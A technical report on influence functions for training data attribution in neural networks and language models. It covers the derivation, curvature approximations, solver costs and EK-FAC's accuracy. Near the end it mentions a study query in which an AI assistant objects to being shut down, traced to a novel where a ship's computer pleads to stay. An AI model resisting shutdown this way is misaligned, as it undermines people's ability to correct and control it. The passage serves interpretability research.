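# Influence functions for data attribution: computing cost and the ranking of outliers as most influential

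## What an influence function computes

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a model does. Influence functions are one of its oldest tools. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how a given output would change if one training example had been left out or had counted for more. Researchers use these estimates to trace a language model's answers back to documents and to find labeling mistakes in datasets. For neural networks, however, the formula takes a lot of computation to evaluate, and the examples it ranks highest are often outliers or mislabeled data.

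Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd data points can shift an estimate. Jaeckel in 1972 and Hampel in 1974 analyzed the effect of infinitesimal changes to the data, and Cook and Weisberg developed diagnostics for regression models around 1980, on datasets as small as 24 observations. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to neural networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

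An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one example were removed from its training set. The direct way to measure this is leave-one-out retraining, which involves deleting the example, training again, and comparing the two models on the output in question, known as the query. Doing this for every example in a training set of a million would take a million training runs. Influence functions avoid those runs by using calculus to approximate the effect of each removal.

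### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, written together as θ. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ fits an example z. For a language model the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual text, so a lower loss means a more likely text. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss over all n training examples small:

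J(θ) = (1/n) · [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

The gradient of a loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. At a minimum of J, the gradient of J is zero. The gradients of the individual examples' losses are generally not zero there, but they cancel out.

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of J. It describes curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. When something disturbs the balance of pulls, the parameters move only a little to restore it in directions where J curves steeply, but much farther in directions where J is nearly flat. Multiplying a pull by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts it into how far the parameters move. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of one of them.

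### Deriving the score

The derivation begins by changing the weight of one example, z, by a small amount ε. The best parameters then depend on ε:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes J(θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

Setting ε = 0 gives the original parameters, θ*. Each example has weight 1/n in J, so setting ε = −1/n removes z.

At a minimum the gradient vanishes, so for every small ε

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

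The left side stays at zero as ε changes, which means that its derivative with respect to ε is zero as well. Write g(z) for the gradient of z's loss at θ*. Differentiating at ε = 0 then gives

H · dθ/dε + g(z) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g(z)

If H is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees that θ(ε) exists and varies smoothly for ε near zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through this step in full. To estimate how deletion changes the parameters, we extend the tangent line at ε = 0 to ε = −1/n, which gives a shift of (1/n) · H⁻¹ g(z).

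What remains is to pass from the parameters to the query, q. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes at the rate −g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z), where the raised T marks an ordinary dot product between the query's gradient and the vector that follows. Dropping the minus sign gives the influence score:

I(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Papers differ on the sign of the influence score. This report follows *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020), where a positive score means that the example helped by making the query more likely, and deleting it should raise the query's loss by about I(z, q)/n. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, so helpful examples have negative scores in their paper.

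### A check on five numbers

The formula is easy to test on a model with a single parameter. If the training data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and the loss is ½(z − θ)², the average loss is smallest at the mean, which is 4. At θ = 4, the gradient for an example z is 4 − z, and the Hessian is 1. For the number 10 the gradient is −6, so the formula predicts that deleting 10 will change the mean by −6/5, or −1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the actual change is −1.5.

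The prediction falls short because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, a fifth of which came from the number 10. Removing 10 leaves the curvature of only four numbers, so the mean moves further than predicted. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this by dividing the predicted shift by 1 − h, where h is the example's own share of the curvature. Here h is 1/5, and −1.2 divided by 0.8 is exactly −1.5, the actual shift. In a large dataset with few parameters, h is tiny and the correction hardly matters. When there are about as many parameters as examples, or more, Rubinstein and Hopkins find that plain influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of deletions, even for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

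A query with the value 9 has a gradient of 4 − 9 = −5 at the mean. The score of 10 is (−5) × (−6) = 30, and the score of 1 is (−5) × 3 = −15. The number 10 helps the model predict 9 because it raises the mean, while the number 1 makes the prediction worse.

### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that θ* is a true minimum, where the gradient of J is zero. It also assumes that H is positive definite, which means that J curves upward in every direction and guarantees that H has an inverse. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights satisfies both assumptions. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence estimates for such models closely match leave-one-out retraining.

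Neural networks usually satisfy neither. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, partly to save computation and partly to avoid overfitting. Koh and Liang trained a network with only 2,616 parameters, which had not converged after 500,000 steps; another 500,000 steps lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. In such a case, a retrained model differs from the original partly because it has trained for longer, not only because an example was deleted.

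A large network typically has more parameters than the data can determine, so the parameters can move in some directions without changing J. The curvature along those directions is zero, so the Hessian H has no inverse. Away from a minimum, J may also curve downward in some directions, and inverting H there would reverse the sign of the estimated shift along them.

### Damping, Gauss-Newton and Fisher

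The usual first remedy is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to H and inverts H + λI instead. This raises the curvature in every direction by λ. With λ = 0.01, the inverse multiplies a gradient along a nearly flat direction of curvature 0.0001 by about 99 instead of 10,000. Koh and Liang used this value on their unconverged network and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in the query's loss for the 100 most influential examples. They retrained starting from the trained parameters, which favors the method.

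Damping also changes what the influence function computes. Bae and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to adding (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ*‖² to the training objective, which penalizes moving the parameters away from their trained values. In the five-number example, λ = 1 would halve the predicted shift from −1.2 to −0.6. Damping can also alter the ranking of examples, because it shrinks the contribution of flat directions far more than that of sharply curved ones. As λ grows, the inverse approaches a constant multiple of the identity, and the ranking approaches the one given by the dot product between gradients.

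If H has negative curvature, λ must be large enough to outweigh it. Researchers avoid this constraint by replacing H with a matrix that never has negative curvature. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, write the Hessian as a sum of two terms, H = G + R. The term G is the Gauss-Newton matrix:

G = (1/n) · Σ Jᵢᵀ Hᵢ Jᵢ

Here Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Hᵢ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. G is what the Hessian would be if the outputs were a linear function of the parameters, and the remainder, R, accounts for their nonlinearity. For common losses, such as squared error and cross-entropy (the negative log-probability described above), Hᵢ has no negative curvature, so G has none either, and G + λI is invertible for any positive λ. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions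 for Group Attribution* (2026) describes substituting G for the Hessian as standard practice.

Dropping R makes a negligible difference when the model fits every training example almost perfectly, because each part of R is multiplied by the derivative of an example's loss with respect to the outputs, which is then close to zero. The difference is also small in very wide networks, which behave almost linearly during training. Outside these cases, Hong and colleagues caution, R may contain curvature that matters for influence scores, and the preference for G comes from research on optimization, where stability matters more than approximating the Hessian accurately.

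A third matrix, the Fisher information matrix, often equals G. To compute it, one runs the model on each training input, draws a label at random from the model's predicted probabilities, takes the gradient of that label's log-probability, and averages the products of each gradient with its own transpose. The result equals G exactly for a classifier or language model that outputs probabilities through softmax and trains with cross-entropy. Barez and colleagues show that this is because both matrices use the same output curvature, diag(π) − ππᵀ, where π is the vector of predicted probabilities. The equality is useful because the Fisher matrix requires only first derivatives. However, the labels must be drawn from the model's predictions. Using the training labels instead produces the "empirical Fisher", which Grosse and colleagues warn has different and less favorable properties.

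With these substitutions the score becomes g(q)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ g(z), with gradients taken at the parameters where training ended. The original derivation no longer applies, but Bae and colleagues argue that the score is still meaningful. They define a modified objective that changes the weight of z while penalizing any departure from the network's current parameters and from its current predictions on the training data. Before the weight changes, the trained network minimizes this objective exactly, even if training has not converged. The damped Gauss-Newton formula gives the rate at which the minimum moves as the weight changes. They call the moving minimum the proximal Bregman response function. It describes a more local change than retraining does, and for many networks the two give different results.

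### Self-influence and the tests of a score

Setting the query equal to the training example gives the example's self-influence, g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z). The self-influence divided by n estimates how much the loss on z would rise if z were missing from the training data. It is never negative when H is positive definite. For the five numbers, the self-influences are 9, 4, 1, 0 and 36, so the outlier's is four times the next largest.

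Influence functions were meant to approximate leave-one-out retraining, which can start from the initial, untrained parameters (a cold start) or from the trained ones (a warm start). When the loss has a single minimum, both end at the same parameters. With neural networks they may not, and Bae and colleagues note that the formula, which uses only information near the trained parameters, corresponds more naturally to a warm start.

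Most current comparisons of attribution methods rely on a test that removes many examples at once, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023). The tester draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and trains a model on each. For a given query, the attribution method predicts each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in that model's subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over queries. If positive scores mean helpful examples, the output should rise as the query becomes more likely, as its log-probability does. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough.

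The LDS is a rank correlation, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. If the output in the five-number example is the mean itself, each number's score is the number minus 4: −3, −2, −1, 0 and 6. Summing these scores over each subset of three ranks the subsets in exactly the order of their true means. The LDS is therefore a perfect 1, even though the same formula gets the effect of deleting 10 wrong by a fifth.

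Randomness in training also lowers the LDS, however good the attribution method is. Two models trained on the same subset differ because of their random starting parameters and the order of their data, so testers usually average several runs per subset to reduce this noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured the noise for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For the median query, the variance due to training randomness was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of subset. With five runs per subset, a perfect method would reach only about 0.77 under the paper's formula for ordinary (Pearson) correlation. On two language tasks the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39, and a perfect method would score above 0.95 with the same number of runs. An LDS of 0.5 on the image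 task is therefore a better result than an LDS of 0.5 on either language task.

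## Where the computing cost comes from

Influence scores for a large model take a lot of computation and storage because they require multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian, computing a gradient for every training example, and storing the results. The Hessian depends only on the model and its training data, so work on the matrix itself needs to be done only once. However, the iterative solvers that Koh and Liang used don't produce a reusable inverse, so they start again for every query. The training gradients don't depend on the query either, as Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) point out in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*. But full gradients are so large that researchers usually discard them and recompute them for the next batch of queries. Storing them would avoid the recomputation, but would take disk space and time to read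 them back when a query arrives.

### The arithmetic for 8 billion parameters

The Hessian of a language model with p = 8 × 10⁹ parameters has a row and a column for each parameter, or p² = 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. At two bytes per entry, a common precision for language models, the matrix takes up about 128 million terabytes. Forming it takes on the order of np² operations for n training examples, and inverting it takes on the order of p³, according to a review by Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. For this model, p³ is about 5 × 10²⁹, so a processor performing 300 trillion operations per second would need more than 50 million years for the inversion.

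A gradient has only one number per parameter, so it takes up 16 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model. Heo and colleagues put the figure at 62.4 GB for a model with 32 billion parameters. Storing one gradient is manageable, but each training example has its own. A corpus of 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), cut into sequences of 512 tokens, contains about 1.95 million training examples. Their gradients for the 8-billion-parameter model would fill 31 petabytes. The Llama 3 models, one of which is this size, were trained on 15 trillion tokens. Cut up in the same way, that corpus would yield about 470 exabytes of gradients, several times the size of the Hessian.

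### Multiplying by the Hessian without writing it down

An influence score uses the inverse Hessian only through its product with one gradient, called an inverse-Hessian-vector product (iHVP). Iterative solvers find this product by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian, which takes much less computation than inverting it.

The product Hv describes how the gradient of the training loss J changes as the parameters move in the direction v. For a small number δ,

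Hv ≈ [∇J(θ + δv) − ∇J(θ − δv)] / 2δ

Two gradient computations are enough to approximate the product of the p-by-p Hessian and a vector v without forming the matrix. Automatic differentiation, the technique used to compute gradients during training, can give the product exactly. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v to get a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to the parameters. For one training example, this takes about as long as computing the gradient.

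The Gauss-Newton matrix G, which usually replaces the Hessian for neural networks, allows a similar shortcut. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, compute the product of G and v with three forward passes and one backward pass. The first two forward passes run the network on a batch of data with its parameters shifted slightly along v and then in the opposite direction, and the difference between the outputs shows how they change along v. The third, at the original parameters, gives the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The backward pass then converts the result into a vector of p numbers.

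### Conjugate gradients

The vector s that solves (H + λI)s = v also minimizes the quadratic function

½ sᵀ(H + λI)s − vᵀs

because the gradient of this function is (H + λI)s − v, which is zero at the solution. A solver can therefore start anywhere and move downhill. Plain gradient descent tends to zigzag when some directions curve much more sharply than others. The method of conjugate gradients avoids this by choosing each new direction d so that dᵀ(H + λI)d′ = 0 for every earlier direction d′. A step along d then leaves the progress along the earlier directions intact. In exact arithmetic the method finishes within p steps, and it often gets close in far fewer.

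Koh and Liang used conjugate gradients for their most careful comparisons with retraining. Each step of this method multiplies a vector by the Hessian of the whole training set, which for a corpus of a billion tokens would take at least as much computation as computing every training gradient once. Estimating the Hessian from a small random batch would make each step faster, but the Hessian differs slightly between batches, so search directions that are conjugate for one batch are not conjugate for the next. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, give this problem as the reason that attribution work typically uses a stochastic solver instead.

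### LiSSA

The usual stochastic solver is LiSSA, short for Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues developed it for optimization, and Koh and Liang adapted it to influence functions. It relies on the geometric series: for any number a between 0 and 2,

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …

The same identity holds for a symmetric matrix if its curvature in every direction lies between 0 and 2. LiSSA multiplies the damped matrix by a small factor α to bring it into that range, and then adds up the series one term at a time:

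r₀ = v

rₜ = v + (I − α(G̃ + λI)) rₜ₋₁

Here G̃ is an estimate of G computed from a new random batch at each step. After T steps, αr_T approximates (G + λI)⁻¹v. Each step takes one matrix-vector product, and the solver stores only a few vectors of length p.

For example, in a single direction with curvature 0.5, with v = 1, α = 1 and no damping, the recursion gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct value of 2.

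Koh and Liang ran LiSSA with one training example per step for 5,000 steps, and averaged 10 repeats. For a logistic regression model trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, the scores closely matched leave-one-out retraining. The computation used 50,000 single-example products, fewer than the number of training examples. One repeat was enough to identify the most influential examples, although the scores were noisier. They also found LiSSA significantly faster than conjugate gradients.

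The settings are harder to choose for larger networks. If α is too large, the recursion diverges. With a curvature of 3 and α = 1, it gives 1, −1, 3, −5 and so on, while the correct answer is ⅓. Keeping α below 1/(c + λ) is safe, where c is the largest curvature of G. Klochkov and Liu estimated c at about 5,600 for Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which puts the safe limit for α at about 0.0002.

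An α that suits the sharpest direction is far too small for the flat ones. In a direction with curvature k, each step removes a fraction α(k + λ) of the remaining error. With α = 1, no damping and a curvature of 0.01, the correct value is 100, but the recursion reaches only about 64 after 100 steps. Large networks have curvatures that differ by many orders of magnitude, so the solver converges much more slowly in flat directions than in sharp ones.

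Damping speeds up convergence in the flat directions, and the number of steps needed depends heavily on the amount of damping. Klochkov and Liu recommend about 2/(λα) steps. With damping of λ = 5, a value they chose for demonstration, this gives 1,000 steps for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 and 2,000 for Mistral. By their error formula, 2,000 steps on Mistral would still leave about 14% of the initial error in a perfectly flat direction. Reducing λ to 0.05 would raise the recommendation for Mistral to 200,000 steps. They run LiSSA on 7-billion-parameter models with four Nvidia A100 data-center processors, but they note that this is feasible only if the damping is large enough.

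Stopping early also adds unintended damping. Wang and colleagues show that cutting the series off after T steps has roughly the same effect as increasing λ by 1/(αT). For Mistral at the settings above, this adds 2.5 to the intended damping of 5. The effect on the scores can be large. In their experiments on small image classifiers, the LDS kept rising as the solver made progress in flat directions, long after it had converged in the sharp ones.

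The batch can also be too small. Suppose that one training example in ten has a curvature of 10 along some direction, while the other nine have none. The average curvature is 1, so α = 0.5 looks safe. If each step samples one example, nine steps in ten leave the error unchanged, and one in ten multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4. Averaged over many runs, the error halves at every step, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5. But the average squared error grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.5 per step, so individual runs can swing far to either side of the right answer. With ten examples per step, that factor drops to about 0.48, and the squared error shrinks until only sampling noise remains.

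To avoid this, Klochkov and Liu recommend a batch size of at least about twice the ratio of G's trace (the sum of its curvatures over all directions) to its largest curvature. This works out to 100 images for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and to 50 and 200 tokens for the two 7-billion-parameter language models, both fewer than in a single ordinary training sequence. When they ran LiSSA on ResNet-18, batches of 100 or 200 images converged faster than batches of 10, even after they averaged ten runs of the small batches.

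Without such a rule, a researcher has to try several settings, each requiring another full solve. Wang and colleagues tried six values of α, from 1 down to 0.00001, on four small tasks. The best value ranged from 0.01 to 1, and the LDS was very sensitive to the choice. Klochkov and Liu replace this search with two measurements, the trace and the largest curvature. A researcher can estimate both from products with random vectors, and needs to do so once per model rather than once per query.

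Influence estimates can go wrong mainly for reasons other than solver error. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared stochastic estimates of this kind with exact inverses on networks small enough to allow both, trained on measurements of iris flowers. The stochastic scores agreed with retraining only slightly less well than the exact scores did. In deeper networks, both agreed less well with retraining, and the gap between them widened.

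### Solving once for the query

The amount of computation depends heavily on the order of multiplication. The score g(q)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g(z) contains the gradients of the query and the training example, and the solver could start from either. Starting from the training examples would require a separate solve for each one. For the 1.95 million sequences in a billion tokens, at 2,000 steps each, that would take 3.9 billion matrix-vector products.

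Koh and Liang start from the query instead. They solve once for

s_test = (G + λI)⁻¹ g(q)

and then take the dot product of s_test with each training gradient. Because G is symmetric, the scores are the same, but the number of matrix-vector products falls from 3.9 billion to 2,000. In the five-number example, where the Hessian is 1, s_test for the query 9 is simply its gradient, −5. Multiplying it by the five training gradients, 3, 2, 1, 0 and −6, gives all the scores at once: −15, −10, −5, 0 and 30. Grosse and colleagues count this ordering among the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining.

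When there are fewer training examples than queries, it takes less computation to solve for the training examples instead. Klochkov and Liu did this when they checked LiSSA on image classifiers, where they wanted the influence of 25 training images on 500 test images. Searches through a training set normally have a handful of queries and millions of training examples, so the queries are the smaller set.

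An iterative solver still has to run again for each new query. EK-FAC, an approximation to G that a researcher fits once per model, reduces the work per query to matrix multiplications. Fitting such an approximation takes considerable time and storage however few queries follow, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes it as worthwhile only for someone who wants enough scores.

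### A gradient for every training example

Once s_test is ready, the dot products take little compute, but they require the gradient of every candidate example. Computing those gradients means running the model forward and backward over the whole corpus, which takes about as much compute as one epoch of training, a single pass through the data. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) estimates that such a pass often costs more than $1 million for the pretraining data of a large language model.

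The search's share of the computation depends on the size of the dataset. In Koh and Liang's digit experiment, the solve required 50,000 matrix-vector products and the search required 55,000 gradients, so the two needed about the same amount of computation. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a billion tokens, the search needs far more. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, 2,000 LiSSA steps, each on one sequence, take about as long as 3,300 gradients, while the search requires 1.95 million gradients. At those settings, the solve for one query is less than 0.2% of the work, so even eliminating it would barely reduce the total.

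Choe and colleagues estimated that, for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, scoring 256 queries against a billion tokens of web text would take 11,300 hours on one A100. They used EK-FAC, so the inverse Hessian already took little compute. At the rental price they quote, $4 per hour, the total would cost about $45,000.

The estimate depends heavily on how many queries share each pass over the data. Their A100 processed 12.2 pairs per second, where a pair is one training sequence and one query, and it handled four queries at a time. It therefore spent about a third of a second on each sequence, or roughly 177 hours on each pass. Scoring 256 queries in groups of four takes 64 passes, and 64 × 177 is about 11,300. If the time per pass stayed the same, other group sizes would give these totals:

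| Queries sharing a pass | Passes for 256 queries | A100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 45,200 |
| 4 | 64 | 11,300 |
| 32 | 8 | 1,400 |
| 256 | 1 | 177 |

Each additional query would add some time to a pass, because it adds a dot product for every training sequence, but computing the gradients probably takes most of the time. The first stage of fitting EK-FAC also runs the model forward and backward over the text, without computing any scores. At the speed that Choe and colleagues report, this stage would take about 160 hours for a billion tokens.

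Memory limits how many queries can share a pass. Each s_test is as long as a gradient, so for this model it takes up 16 GB, and an A100 with 80 GB must also hold the model and its intermediate results. Grosse and colleagues compress the solved queries so that hundreds fit in memory. Queries must also be available together to share a pass, so a researcher who studies one answer before choosing the next has to run a full pass for each one. At the same speed, a pass over Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would take about 2.7 million A100 hours. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of their models' pretraining data, at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens for most of their experiments.

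### Keeping the gradients

Storing the gradients would avoid the repeated passes, but at full size it makes little economic sense. Choe and colleagues quote about $0.03 per hour to rent a terabyte of storage, so the 31 petabytes of gradients for a billion tokens would cost about $940 per hour. Two days of storage would cost as much as recomputing the gradients for all 256 queries in groups of four.

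Reading stored gradients from disk is also slow. A drive that reads 7 GB per second takes more than two seconds to load a 16 GB gradient, while the A100 in Choe and colleagues' test computed one and scored it against four queries in a third of a second. Grosse and colleagues also concluded that saving full gradients to disk would not help, because loading them takes longer than recomputing them.

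If the gradients are compressed and stored, later queries can reuse them without another pass through the model. For a 32-billion-parameter model, Heo and colleagues took about 0.25 seconds per example to compute the gradient, compress it and write it to disk on a B200, a newer Nvidia processor. At that rate, 1.95 million examples would take about 134 hours of processor time. After that, most of the time for each query goes to reading the stored gradients. *LoRIF* (2026) timed queries against gradients compressed with an earlier method, LoGra, and found that loading the gradients took up 96% of the 211 seconds.

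## Approximating or replacing the inverse Hessian

Researchers can avoid running a slow iterative solver for every query by replacing the Gauss-Newton matrix G with a simpler matrix that they invert once and reuse. The usual choice is EK-FAC. Other methods keep only the directions of highest curvature, ignore curvature altogether, or estimate its effect by sampling.

### A layer's curvature as two small matrices

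EK-FAC builds on K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training. Most of a network's parameters are weights that connect a layer's inputs to its outputs. A layer with M inputs and P outputs multiplies its input vector a by a P-by-M matrix of weights. For a single input, the gradient with respect to those weights is

d aᵀ

where d lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's P outputs. The gradient has MP entries, but just M + P numbers determine all of them.

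Written out as one long vector, the gradient is the Kronecker product a ⊗ d, which contains every entry of a multiplied by every entry of d. The layer's block of G is the average of that vector times its own transpose, with labels drawn from the model's predictions as for the Fisher matrix:

G_layer = E[aaᵀ ⊗ ddᵀ]

K-FAC assumes that a and d are statistically independent, so that the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

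G_layer ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ddᵀ] = A ⊗ S

It also assumes that weights in different layers don't interact, which sets every entry of G that links two layers to zero.

Inversion now takes far less computation because (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. If V is the layer's part of the gradient arranged as a P-by-M matrix, multiplying it by this inverse gives S⁻¹VA⁻¹. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its exact block of G has 4.5 quadrillion entries, while A and S together have 285 million. Inverting the exact block would take on the order of (MP)³, or 3 × 10²³, operations. Inverting A and S takes about M³ + P³, or 4 × 10¹², roughly 70 billion times fewer.

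For a network with p parameters and equally wide layers, Wang and colleagues estimate that the approximation takes on the order of p^1.5 operations, compared with p³ for exact inversion. With 8 billion parameters, that is about 7 × 10¹⁴ operations instead of 5 × 10²⁹. Estimating A and S still requires a pass over training data.

### What the eigenvalue correction adds

The independence assumption can badly distort the curvature. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. On half of the examples, the inputs are 2 and 0, and d is 1. On the other half, the inputs are 0 and 1, and d is 3. The gradient for the first weight is 2 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest, so the curvature along that weight, which is the average of the squared gradient, is 2. The same calculation gives 4.5 for the second weight.

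K-FAC averages the squared inputs and the squared output derivatives separately, then multiplies the averages. The mean squares of the inputs are 2 and 0.5, and the mean square of the output derivative d is 5, so the curvature estimates for the two directions are 10 and 2.5. The first estimate is five times too large, and the flatter direction wrongly gets the higher estimate.

EK-FAC, which George and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each of them directly. These directions are the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S, which can be computed from the eigenvectors of A and S separately. A second pass over the data projects each gradient onto these directions and averages the squared components. In the example above, the directions are the two weights, and EK-FAC recovers their curvatures, 2 and 4.5, exactly.

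Computing an iHVP means rotating the gradient into the same directions, dividing each entry by its curvature plus the damping λ, and rotating the result back.

However, Hong and colleagues point out that the correction can't fix K-FAC's directions if they are wrong. Suppose that the first input is always 2 or −2 and the second always 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and that d is 3 when their signs agree and 1 when they differ. EK-FAC measures curvatures of 20 and 5 along the two weights. But the gradients for the two weights now vary together, so the flattest direction combines both weights and has a curvature of 1.5. The exact inverse multiplies a gradient along that direction by 0.65, while EK-FAC's inverse never multiplies a gradient by more than 0.2.

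EK-FAC also takes more memory than the model. It stores the eigenvectors of A and S and one curvature per weight, for a total of M/P + P/M + 1 numbers per weight. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the total is 5.25 numbers per weight.

### EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest models researchers had applied influence functions to were image classifiers with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

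Grosse and colleagues first had to account for a language model applying the same weights to every token. For a sequence of 512 tokens, each layer's gradient is a sum of 512 terms of the form d aᵀ. The average square of this sum is 512 times that of one term if the terms are unrelated, and 512² times if they are identical. Real gradients probably fall between these extremes, at a point that varies by direction. Grosse and colleagues expect more correlation between tokens in directions related to a text's topic than in directions related to grammar. They estimated A and S as if the tokens were independent, and then measured the curvatures with the full, summed gradients.

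Grosse and colleagues also simplified the problem by computing influence through only part of the transformer, the standard design for language models. They used only the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. They treated everything else as fixed, including the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. For the largest models, they also split each layer's matrices into smaller blocks to save memory.

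*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) measured how leaving out attention layers affects EK-FAC's accuracy on a language model with about 1.6 million parameters in its attention and MLP layers. The accuracy score was 0.612 with both kinds of layer and 0.523 with the MLP layers alone, a relative drop of 14.5%. The attention layers held a quarter of the parameters.

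Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC's accuracy with that of LiSSA and a plain dot product between gradients, on small regression and image-classification models and the 810-million-parameter language model. On every task, EK-FAC's scores correlated with the target about as well as LiSSA's, and both did better than the dot product. For several queries, EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA, even including the time to fit it. On the language model, the dot product's top sequences had no noticeable relationship to the query, while EK-FAC's clearly shared words with it.

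This test compared the estimates with the proximal Bregman response function, the local change that the damped Gauss-Newton formula describes. It therefore shows that EK-FAC is about as good as LiSSA at computing influence functions, but it doesn't show that either can predict the result of retraining. Grosse and colleagues thought retraining would take too much computation, and they ran no accuracy test on the three larger models.

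The scores for those models do look sensible. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. The 810-million-parameter model's top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise unrelated to it. The 52-billion-parameter model's top sequence came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

Grosse and colleagues found that no single training sequence had much effect. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence to the training data would raise the log-probability of the reply by about 1. For the eight queries whose scores they plotted, no sequence scored above 1, and sequences rarely scored above 0.1. Influence also fell to nearly zero when the key phrases in a training sequence appeared in the opposite order from the query.

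EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so each score is a sum of contributions from the layers. Grosse and colleagues used this to see where in the network the influence arises. On average it was spread about evenly, but the middle layers gave higher scores to sequences with an abstract connection to the query, and the layers near the input and output gave higher scores to sequences with similar wording.

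### Which approximation loses the most accuracy

Going from the Hessian to K-FAC takes four steps: replacing the Hessian with G, dropping the interactions between layers, adopting K-FAC's directions (which gives EK-FAC), and replacing the measured curvatures with K-FAC's products. Hong and colleagues tested each step on networks small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and varied the length of training and the networks' depth and width. For each of the eight settings, they computed the LDS by retraining about 5,000 models, using 50 random seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data.

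Better approximations generally gave better scores. The exact Hessian and G did best, followed by G without interactions between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC, in that order. The gaps narrowed as training approached convergence and widened with depth.

The table shows how much of the total drop in LDS, from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, came from each step. The last column gives the final step's share of the error in the matrix itself. Hong and colleagues measured this error by multiplying training gradients by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian, and checking how far the results were from the original gradients.

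| Depth, width, epochs | Hessian to G | Dropping links between layers | K-FAC's directions | K-FAC's curvatures | K-FAC's curvatures: share of matrix error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 16, 10 | 72% | 13% | −2% | 18% | 60% |
| 8, 16, 100 | 19% | 26% | 30% | 24% | 58% |
| 8, 16, 1,000 | 5% | 47% | 9% | 39% | 41% |
| 4, 16, 100 | 40% | 25% | 12% | 24% | 52% |
| 1, 16, 100 | 12% | 9% | 34% | 46% | 65% |
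| 1, 32, 100 | 12% | 47% | 10% | 31% | 70% |
| 1, 64, 100 | 19% | 25% | 21% | 35% | 35% |
| 1, 128, 100 | 14% | 43% | 10% | 32% | 45% |

K-FAC's curvatures cause the most matrix error in six of the eight settings. The LDS figures don't support the abstract's claim that they also cause most of the loss in attribution accuracy. The curvatures are the largest cause in only two settings and never account for more than 46% of the loss. In three settings, the largest loss comes from dropping the interactions between layers.

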